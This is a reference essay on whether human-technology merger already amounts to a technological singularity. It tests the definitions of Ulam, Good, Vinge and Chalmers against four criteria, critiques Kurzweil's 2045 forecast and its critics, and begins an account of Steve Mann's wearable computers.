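# Does merging humans with technology already amount to a technological singularity?

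## What "singularity" has meant, and four tests for it

A technological singularity is a point or period at which technology changes human affairs so deeply that earlier experience no longer guides us. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s without agreeing on what must cause the change. Many reserve the word for the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. Others hold that the singularity is the gradual merging of people with technology, already under way through wearable computers, phones, implants and life-extending medicine.

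Two examples illustrate the dispute. In the first, a person walks down a street wearing glasses with a camera and a small display. A computer processes the camera's picture, shows the result to the wearer and reacts to what the wearer does next. The person and computer work as one system, and a connection this close is a merger. In the second, a machine that is better than any engineer at designing machines designs its own successor, which then designs an even better machine.

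The glasses example illustrates how closely a person and a device can work together, but not how capable the pair is, since the display may only name the streets. The self-designing machine example is about capability and what it leads to, and the machine needs no human wearer. Whether the two camps contradict each other depends on what the word "singularity" requires, and the texts that gave the word its meaning are short enough to check.

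### The texts that introduced the idea

John von Neumann, a mathematician who also worked on the theory of computing, died in 1957. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not carry on as they had before. The only record of the conversation is one sentence in that article, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The sentence describes accelerating change and a break in the way people live, but it doesn't mention greater-than-human intelligence or give a date.

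The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. The passage does not contain the word "singularity", though later writers often treat the intelligence explosion and the singularity as the same idea. Good also predicted that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations).

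In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that the date would be 1978. He also allowed that humans might drive the explosion instead. If machines hit a ceiling, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development in the sciences and arts would lie with specially bred men and women.

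The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word and the mechanism together. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that we would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Later in the essay he also calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. In this runaway, superhuman minds create still more intelligent ones on a still shorter timescale, until our models of the world fail and we have to discard them.

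Vinge's essay is also the merger camp's best authority, because it lists four routes to superhuman intelligence and only one is a computer that "wakes up" by itself. The others are large networks that wake up together with their users, very intimate interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human intellect. Vinge contrasts artificial intelligence with intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with tools, interfaces or biology. He thought amplification was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He also thought it was already under way, since every improvement in people's access to information was "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. The projects he recommended included interfaces that free the user from sitting in front of a computer,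 a description that fits wearables.

But Vinge counted an intimate interface only if its users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He treated portable computers as a project on the way to that point. Citing him for the view that wearing a computer already amounts to the singularity leaves out this condition.

### Attempts to sort the meanings

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" in so many ways that several writers tried to classify the uses. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, identified three schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong claim in each.

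The core claim of the accelerating-change school, where Yudkowsky places the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision. The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and so create a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind would take a mind at least as smart. The intelligence-explosion school follows Good. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence,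 an intelligence far beyond that of the most able humans.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future is predictable and that superhuman designers will not break the trend. Yudkowsky also included merger in two of the core claims. People with brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, would probably use their added intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.

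Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Some overlap with Yudkowsky's schools. Others are quite different, such as the inflexion point, where growth begins to slow, or infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any people think plausible. The phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation, suits the merger camp better than anything in Good or Vinge. Sandberg compares it with episodes in evolution in which smaller units joined into a larger whole, as single cells did in multicellular bodies. On this model, part or all of humanity might become a kind of super-organism. But the idea is almost purely qualitative. Sandberg remarks that the transition remains undefined unless someone specifies how the parts interact, and without that it is hard to see what observation would show whether it had happened.

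The most careful of these treatments is *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers. He distinguished a loose sense of the word, in which ever more rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, between these two, is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not the machines also become ever faster. Chalmers uses AI+ for an artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, for a system at least as far above that human as the human is above a mouse.

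Good's argument moves from the first to the second with little comment. Chalmers points out that this step depends on a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. Suppose a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the machines would never become superintelligent, because even an endless series of generations would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point.

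A sceptic might also deny that "intelligence" names one measurable thing. Chalmers answers that the argument requires only some ability that amplifies itself, perhaps the ability to write programs, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Each such link needs its own evidence, because programming ability could grow explosively without wisdom doing the same.

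Chalmers partly agrees with advocates of merger. He stipulates that people with brain implants, and other minds extended by technology, count as artificial, so a person with a powerful enough implant would be an AI+. Such a person might find further enhancements that unenhanced people could not, and so start an intelligence explosion. But living neurons are slow, and the brain's architecture may impose other limits. He therefore suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage" of the process.

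### Whether it has to be sudden

The original texts on the singularity give little support to a common objection to the merger view, that wearables and implants spread too slowly to count. That objection relies on popular accounts, which usually describe the singularity as sudden.

Ulam's sentence describes acceleration but gives no timescale. Good's famous passage gives none either, and its argument works whether each generation of machines takes a week or a decade. The word "explosion" does suggest haste, and in the 1962 essay Good had explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He expected medicine, among other fields, to make giant strides every month. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a similar expectation from Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our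 feeble powers". Good and Turing therefore both expected speed, but they presented it as a forecast. Good also measured it against the past pace of science, which is a lower bar than change too fast for anyone to respond to.

Vinge came closest to making speed essential. He wrote of a runaway "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. But he said only that the singularity would "probably" occur faster than any earlier technical revolution, because it involves a runaway. Twelve years later, Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* contrasted a hard takeoff with a soft one, in which the complete transition takes years and even its beginning and end may be "a matter of debate". So although Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, he allowed that people might live through one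 while disagreeing about whether it had begun.

Later summaries made the forecast sound faster. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add the word "quickly" when they paraphrase Good's claim that machines would leave human intelligence behind. A magazine report, IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), put the length of each machine generation at weeks or days. An archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*, says superintelligence would "abruptly" trigger runaway growth. Academic writers were more careful. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe "an event or phase". Chalmers writes that AI++ would follow "soon after" AI+, but specifies that this means within decades.

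Most of this discussion now uses the terms hard and soft takeoff. A takeoff is the rise from human-level to far superhuman intelligence. It is hard if it happens too quickly for people to correct its course, and soft if they have time to do so. *AI takeoff*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, puts a hard takeoff at minutes, days or months. Some writers call a soft takeoff "slow", which can mislead. The LessWrong essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a rise can be smooth and still be quick overall. In a smooth takeoff, developers use AI for AI research early, so progress may speed up sooner than it would if little happened until a late jump.

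### How growth can reach a singular point

Part of the trouble with the word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. A simple equation shows when growth has such a point. Let *I* stand for ability on some scale, and let the rate of growth depend on the ability already reached:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*p*

The left side is the rate at which ability rises. The constant *c* sets the general pace, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly present ability contributes to further progress. If *p* is zero, there is no feedback and ability rises at a constant rate. Sandberg discusses the same equation as a model of the growth of knowledge.

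Start with *I* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the exponent.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability after *t* years | (1 + 0.05*t*)² | e^(0.1*t*) | 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) |
| After 5 years | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| After 9 years | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| After 9.9 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| First doubling takes | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
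| Second doubling takes | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |

All three curves involve feedback, since greater ability produces faster progress. With *p* = 0.5, the feedback is weak and each doubling takes longer than the one before. With *p* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The intervals of 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on add up to ten years, so the formula reaches infinity at year ten. Chalmers quotes an early argument by Yudkowsky that follows the same pattern, in which AI designers double their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months.

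The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth, which has no singular point. Ability is finite at every date, and the doubling time never changes. Where the curve appears to bend sharply upwards on a graph depends on the scale of the axes. People living at year 5 and at year 500 would both see slow growth behind them and a steep climb ahead. Someone who calls exponential progress a singularity therefore needs a separate criterion for when it happens, such as machines passing human ability.

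Any exponent above 1 produces a singular date, at 1/(*c*(*p* − 1)) years. With *p* = 1.1, that date is a hundred years away. After nine years, ability reaches 2.57 on that curve and 2.46 on a plain exponential. Few measures of technological progress are precise enough to distinguish these values, so a short run of data is weak evidence for or against a singular date.

No real process reaches infinity, because growth uses energy, matter and time. Even exponential growth must eventually slow if it depends on material resources, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. The limits may still be very distant. Sandberg cites a physical bound on the order of 10^43 bits for the information that an object of one kilogram and about one metre could hold, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the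 limits of what physics permits. When an equation predicts infinite growth on some date, the best reading is that it will stop applying before then and some other pattern will take over.

World population, for example, fitted a curve of the *p* = 2 type fairly well for a long stretch of history. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an extrapolation in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026", a date that passed last month. Actual population has fallen below such curves since about 1970.

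### Four tests

The definitions combine a few conditions, and it helps to consider each one separately. This reference does so with four tests of its own, which none of the writers above set out in this form.

- Level test: is there now an intelligence clearly beyond the most able unaided humans?
- Feedback test: does each gain in ability make the next gain come sooner?
- Speed test: does the change come too fast for people and institutions to adapt while it happens?
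- Rupture test: does the change make later human affairs impossible to foresee from earlier ones?

The level test comes from Good and Vinge. It sets the bar at Chalmers's AI+, well short of superintelligence. It doesn't depend on what the system is made of, so a person with an implant could pass. The word "unaided" keeps the bar from rising each time people adopt a new tool, but it also makes the test easy to pass on narrow tasks. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. The test therefore has to cover a wide range of intellectual work, as Good's definition does.

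A case passes the feedback test if *p* in the equation is above zero, as it is for many ordinary technologies. An explosion also requires each doubling to take less time than the last. Where a case includes figures, we can check whether they support an explosion or only feedback.

The speed test draws on the idea of a hard takeoff, but measures speed against human adaptation rather than a fixed number of days. Feedback alone does not determine whether a change passes the test. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, whose model Sandberg summarises, assumed that AI systems would join the research community that improves computers. His equations reach a singular point 4.6 years after the start at one level of spending and 21.5 years after it at a hundredth of that level. Delays also affect the speed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in AI software,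 which take effect as soon as developers have trained a new model, from improvements in chip production, which require new factories to be built first.

The rupture test comes from Ulam's report and Vinge's essay, and it is the hardest of the four to apply. People living through a change cannot yet compare what followed with what they could have foreseen. Failed forecasts also prove little because, as Sandberg notes, experts are usually poor at long-range prediction even in quiet times. A change should pass only if earlier experience has stopped being a guide across much of life, which requires more than surprise at a new product.

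A case can pass one test and fail the others. Sandberg describes a "linear" singularity, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. Observers notice little while it is far below the human range, then are startled when it crosses that range and keeps rising. This case meets the level test without any feedback. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are the differences between a singularity…* argues that speed and feedback can also occur without each other. Human engineers might produce a sudden leap in AI without any self-improvement by the machines, and self-improvement might be gradual, at least at first.

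The table shows which tests a case must pass to satisfy each definition. "Expected" marks something the author predicted but did not include in the definition.

| Definition | Level | Feedback | Speed | Rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, reporting von Neumann | no | suggested by "ever accelerating" | no | required |
| Good, intelligence explosion | required | required | expected | expected |
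| Vinge | required | required | expected | required |
| Yudkowsky, accelerating change (core claim) | no | required | no | no |
| Yudkowsky, event horizon (core claim) | required | no | no | strong claim only |
| Yudkowsky, intelligence explosion (core claim) | required | required | strong claim only | no |
| Chalmers, core sense | required | required | no | no |

The speed column contains no plain "required", so taking fifty years does not disqualify a merger. Critics who say it does are relying on the later summaries. The real obstacle is the level column, which rules out any merger that leaves the combined person and machine within the ordinary human range, however close the connection. Advocates of the merger view can avoid this test by using Ulam's sentence or accelerating change alone as their definition. Under Ulam's sentence, they must still show a break in human affairs. Accelerating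 change alone covers so much of the history of technology that it gives them no reason to single out the present.

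## Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a merger by 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed early text- and speech-recognition systems, is the best-known advocate of the view that the singularity will be a merger of humans and technology. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and to multiply their intelligence millions of times by 2045. His view gives little support to the claim that today's devices already amount to a singularity, because his definition requires much more than a close connection between a person and a machine.

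### What Kurzweil means by the word

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He also called it the culmination of the merger between human thinking and technology. In a Q&A from the same year, *So what is the singularity?*, he distinguished the merger from the singularity. Tiny robots would spread through people's bodies and brains, but the resulting merger was "just the precursor". The singularity would come when machines that redesign themselves made technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

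Nineteen years later, Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity included merger. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud (on remote computers), gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes.

Every version of Kurzweil's singularity includes an enormous rise in intelligence, so it has to pass the level test. It also has to pass the speed test, which none of the earlier definitions strictly required. The rupture he describes is milder than Vinge's. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, but he thinks people can still reason about what lies beyond. He also expects enhanced people to adapt as the change happens, so the break would be sharpest for those who stay unenhanced.

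His view resembles one meaning of "singularity" that the transhumanist philosopher Max More set out in a conversation with him, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). In this meaning, the singularity is a surge, a historically brief passage to a new human condition, which different people may go through at different times. Both men preferred it to the other two meanings More set out, a wall beyond which nobody can predict anything and a takeover by AI that leaves humans behind. Because a surge can begin long before it peaks, Kurzweil could write in 2005 that the transition was in its early stages and still date the singularity to 2045.

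### The law of accelerating returns

The forecast rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. He gave More a simple mathematical version. Let *V* be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, so each grows at a rate proportional to its own size. This is the case *p* = 1 in the growth equation of the previous section, which gives ordinary exponential growth with no singular date.

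Kurzweil then adds a second level of growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years at mid-century and every year by its end. He attributes this to the money that a successful industry attracts. Such a curve rises faster than an ordinary exponential but, like an ordinary exponential, stays finite at every date.

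He makes a similar claim about technical progress as a whole, whose rate he says doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure assumes that progress runs at twice the starting rate for the first decade, four times for the second, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth. If the rate rose smoothly instead, the total would be closer to 15,000 years. The claim is hard to check because progress has no agreed unit.

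Computing power per dollar is easier to measure. In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that it was doubling about every year. The 2024 book reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the first book came out. Yearly doubling over those eighteen years would have produced a factor of about 260,000. The actual growth works out to one doubling every sixteen months, the same figure Kurzweil gives elsewhere in the book. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, but by his own figures the doubling time grew longer after 2005, although the second level of growth should have made it shorter.

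### The steps to 2045

Kurzweil's first milestone is human-level AI by 2029, a date he has kept since 1999. His standard is a strict version of the Turing test. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. In 2005 he argued that supercomputers would soon match the brain's raw processing power, which he put at 10^16 calculations per second. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. Scanners were doubling in resolution every year, he wrote, and researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

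The progress he cites in 2024 came largely from systems that learn from huge collections of data, such as the large language models GPT-4 and Gemini. Their designers did not need a region-by-region model of the brain. Later forecasts have come closer to his date of 2029 for human-level machine intelligence. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast was around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026.

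The next step is to connect the brain physically to computers. In the 2005 account, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream to the capillaries of the brain, without surgery, and exchange signals with neurons there. In an earlier talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil said the robots would make contact in billions of places at once, rather than through "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer. In the 2024 book, the goal is to link the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that supports abstract thought, to the cloud during the 2030s.

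This is the weakest step because the law of accelerating returns provides little evidence for it. Cheaper computing may help engineers design such robots, but a price trend cannot show that the robots will work safely inside a living brain, a task far beyond present brain-computer interfaces. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, to mature in the 2020s and to make almost any product from cheap raw materials, but he now expects it to mature in the 2030s. His longevity forecast relies partly on the same robots.

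The last step in Kurzweil's forecast depends on the artificial part of the mind continuing to grow while the brain's own capacity stays roughly fixed. He expects the artificial part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the connection arrives, and to extend people's minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. The arithmetic is reasonable, since going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at one doubling every sixteen months.

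But these figures measure computing capacity. The claim that more capacity would lead to better science, or to anything else people care about, needs its own evidence, as does the same claim about Chalmers's self-amplifying abilities.

| | Kurzweil in 2005 | Kurzweil in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for computing power per dollar to double | about a year | about sixteen months |
| AI passes the Turing test | by the end of the 2020s | by 2029 |
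| Nanotechnology matures | 2020s | 2030s |
| Singularity | 2045 | around 2045 |
| Scale of the change by then | machine intelligence created that year is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 | human minds extended millions of times |
| Present position | "early stages" of the transition | start of its "culmination" |

### Why the early 2030s do not count

Kurzweil chose 2045 using a calculation that also shows how demanding his threshold for a singularity is. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book. The book projects that in the early 2030s, a thousand dollars will buy about 10^17 computations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's production would therefore add about 10^26 computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined.

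Kurzweil writes that this state of computation "will not represent the Singularity", because it does not yet profoundly expand our intelligence. Many people would already call it a singularity. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 computations per second and the intelligence produced each year to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence in 2005.

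The passage is about future computers and does not mention wearables, but if a yearly output of machines equal to all the human brains on Earth falls short of a singularity, so do a phone and a pair of display glasses. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the fourth being technology and the fifth the merger of human thought with machines, and writes, "Humans are now in the Fourth Epoch." He had written a paper in 2013 with Steve Mann, the wearable-computing pioneer, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, but eleven years later he still placed the merger in the future.

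AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never explains why a factor of a billion in his calculation marks the singularity. A billion might be an upper bound, by which point something disruptive must have happened, but the changes he predicts for the early 2030s already look disruptive. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he also said that the non-biological part of our intelligence will come to predominate, and "that's basically what we mean by the singularity". By that definition the singularity could come well before 2045, because he had written in 2005 that this part would predominate as early as the 2030s.

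The timing is also hard to reconcile with the observed trend. Computing power per dollar would have to rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which means about thirty doublings in some fifteen years, or one every six months. At the observed rate of one every sixteen months, thirty doublings take forty years, which moves the date to the early 2070s. Higher spending or more efficient software could make up part of the difference, but the 2005 argument does not rely on either to do so. The 2024 forecast of a millions-fold extension is more modest and easier to fit to the trend, provided that the connection to the brain arrives on time.

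### His latest statements

On the *Moonshots* podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil said of human-level AI, "I still predict 2029," according to TeamDay's summary, *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. He also still expected the singularity by 2045. He mentioned Elon Musk's forecast of 2026 and said people would not really be convinced that year, though they might be in 2027 or 2028.

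Kurzweil's most recent statement is looser. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (21 November 2026), he was asked whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. He replied that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". By this account, an AI system counts as an extension of humanity even if nobody has an implant. That is closer to the gradual view than either of his two definitions, but he did not say that the singularity had arrived. Fortune also identifies him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, so he has a professional interest in the merger he predicts.

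The same article quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, radical enhancement could produce a superintelligence that is no longer the person who chose to be enhanced. Good's definition would still apply, since it requires only the intelligence, but it would be odd to describe the result as people becoming smarter.

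In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says he thinks a person is a pattern of information, and he points out that the particles in a body change within weeks while the pattern continues. This supports the idea that a person survives when their parts are replaced and the pattern is preserved. It gives less support for survival when an enhancement makes the artificial part of a mind millions of times larger than the original, because the pattern changes too.

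### Curves, knees and charts

Some of the best-known objections to Kurzweil concern the shapes of his curves. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that he mistakes S-curves for exponentials. Growth along an S-curve accelerates at first, then slows and levels off as it approaches a limit. The early part of the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a good fit to past data cannot show which of the two a technology is following.

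Kurzweil agrees that particular technologies level off, but he argued in the Edge talk that a new one takes over each time. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors replaced them. He counts five such paradigms in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expects three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. The disagreement is therefore about whether a successor will always arrive in time. The four transitions so far are some evidence that it will, but they do not prove it.

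Modis also tested the forecast against events. In a 2021 article, he wrote that the previous twenty years had produced no milestone as important as nuclear energy, the transistor, the discovery of DNA's structure or the internet, although the exponential trend implied about five. A list made after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would probably include recent AI, but an exponential trend should have produced milestones throughout those twenty years.

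Critics also dispute the "knee" of the curve, the point where Kurzweil says exponential growth turns explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, like Modis, objected that an exponential has no knee, for the reason given in the previous section. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effect on the world changes. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far greater.

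That is a fair defence, but it makes the knee a judgement about when a technology starts to matter, and Kurzweil's judgement has changed. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, but in 2024 he wrote that the steep part of the curve had begun in the early 2020s. Hofstadter, who had never ruled out a singularity in the distant future, also changed his view after ChatGPT and came to expect dramatic change much sooner.

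The response was to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had criticised Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity". The chart's horizontal axis shows how long ago an important event happened, and its vertical axis how long it took until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The gaps between events shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line.

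Kelly argued that a chart built this way always places the singularity at "now". If a historian lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, shrinking towards the historian's own date. A historian in 1700 who chose events in the same way would have found a singularity in 1700. People tend to choose events like this because they remember more of the recent past and find it more important.

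Kurzweil replied that extending the line into the future was "utterly invalid" on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated. In saying so, he concedes much of Kelly's point. The chart cannot give a date for the singularity, so the date has to come from the computing trend alone.

Kurzweil responds separately to critics who say he picked events to fit the line. His 2005 book combines fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and these show the same acceleration. Two of the fifteen are by Modis, who also merged the lists into 28 milestones that Kurzweil reprints to support his case.

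The lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil's own choices created the pattern. They are less useful against Kelly's objection, because the compilers all looked back from roughly the same date, and combining their lists does not remove a bias they share. The early part of the chart is less open to doubt, since life did spend a very long time as single cells. The last few centuries are the most doubtful part, because the choice of events there largely determines how steep the acceleration looks.

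### The Singularity Institute and Singularity University

Popular accounts often treat Kurzweil's singularity and Good's intelligence explosion as one idea. Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the intelligence explosion years before Kurzweil did, as Kurzweil's own book acknowledges, but *The Prophet*, a profile of Kurzweil in The New Republic, describes the explosion as something he "would later name the Singularity".

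People who used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion noticed the difference early. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a June 2002 message to the SL4 mailing list, criticized him for defending "ordinary technological progress". It cited his timeline for the price of computing, in which a thousand dollars buys the power of one human brain and, a decade later, of a thousand brains. That increase is the familiar yearly doubling, so the timeline assumes that the arrival of greater-than-human minds would not change the pace.

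Kurzweil expects machines to improve their own designs, faster and faster. He thinks this will keep the existing trend going once progress becomes too quick for human engineers, whereas his critics expected it to break the trend.

Each meaning had its own organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which worked mainly on the intelligence explosion and how to make it safe. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. The summits covered more than the institute's own research, and Kurzweil spoke at the first one, at Stanford University.

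Kurzweil and Diamandis announced Singularity University in 2009. The unaccredited private organisation's stated mission is to help leaders "apply exponential technologies to address humanity's grand challenges". Its early programmes included a ten-week graduate course and shorter courses for executives. Students could complete them without taking a view on whether machines would surpass human intelligence.

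In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit from the institute, which agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. This left the word "singularity" with the organisation that taught courses on new technology in general, rather than the one that studied Good's intelligence explosion.

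## Steve Mann's wearable computers

Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer and professor at the University of Toronto, has built and worn computers since the 1970s. His best-known device, the EyeTap, places a camera, a computer and a small projector in the path of the light entering the wearer's eye. He also developed the theory of humanistic intelligence, which describes how a person and a computer can work as a single system. Mann lived with wearable computers for decades before AI glasses went on sale, so his work is a good case for asking whether a close connection between a person and a computer is enough for a singularity.

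### From a wave machine to the EyeTap

Other people built wearable electronics before Mann. In the early 1960s, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon made concealed timing devices to gain an advantage at roulette, and in 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described a head-mounted three-dimensional display. Mann was interested in seeing the world differently. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Mann* (2017), he recalled that his grandfather taught him to weld when he was four. Through the dark welding glass, he could see little but a speck of light, and he thought there had to be a better way to see.

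In 1974, at age twelve, Mann built what he calls the world's first wearable computer. It was an amplifier on a strap that picked up sound or radio signals and displayed them on a row of electric lamps. It let the wearer see radio waves, which no unaided person can do, though most people today would probably call it a measuring instrument.

Mann (2016) explains in *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* that the idea came from an old, broken oscilloscope. An oscilloscope normally moves a dot steadily from left to right while the incoming signal moves it up and down, which draws a graph of the signal against time. Mann's had lost its left-to-right movement, so he pushed the whole instrument sideways by hand. It then drew the signal against the instrument's position in the room.

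A radio wave travels far too fast for anyone to follow, so the circuit first has to cancel its motion. It does this by multiplying the received wave by a copy of the transmitted signal:

cos(*ωt* − *kx*) × cos(*ωt*) = ½ cos(2*ωt* − *kx*) + ½ cos(*kx*)

Here *t* is time, *x* is position, *ω* sets how fast the wave oscillates, and *k* sets how closely its crests are spaced. The first term on the right oscillates at about twice the original rate, and a filter removes it. The second term does not contain *t*, so it describes a stationary wave, which Mann calls a "sitting wave". For a radio signal at 10 gigahertz, the sitting wave's crests are three centimetres apart. Sweeping the lamps through the air makes the wave's shape visible to the eye or in a long-exposure photograph.

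At the museum, Mann used a replica to show that fingers placed over a phone's antenna weaken its signal. Someone using the device gets new evidence about how the phone works but still has to interpret it.

*Humanistic Intelligence*, Mann's 1997 essay, describes an apparatus that grew out of his work in the 1970s and that he completed in 1980. Various versions combined a backpack computer with a radio link and a display over one or both eyes. In a performance piece called *My Manager*, a remote "manager" communicated with him over the link, so other people could not be sure whether his thoughts were his own. By 1997 he had moved much of the equipment into his clothing, including a radar set, heart and footstep sensors and a 133-megahertz processor.

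The radar let Mann sense what was behind him. When someone approached, small vibrating devices pressed against the left or right of his back to match the person's position. The sensation was faint when the person was 20 or 30 metres away and difficult to ignore when they were within stabbing distance. Mann calls this "synthetic synesthesia", because the computer translates a signal people cannot sense into one they can.

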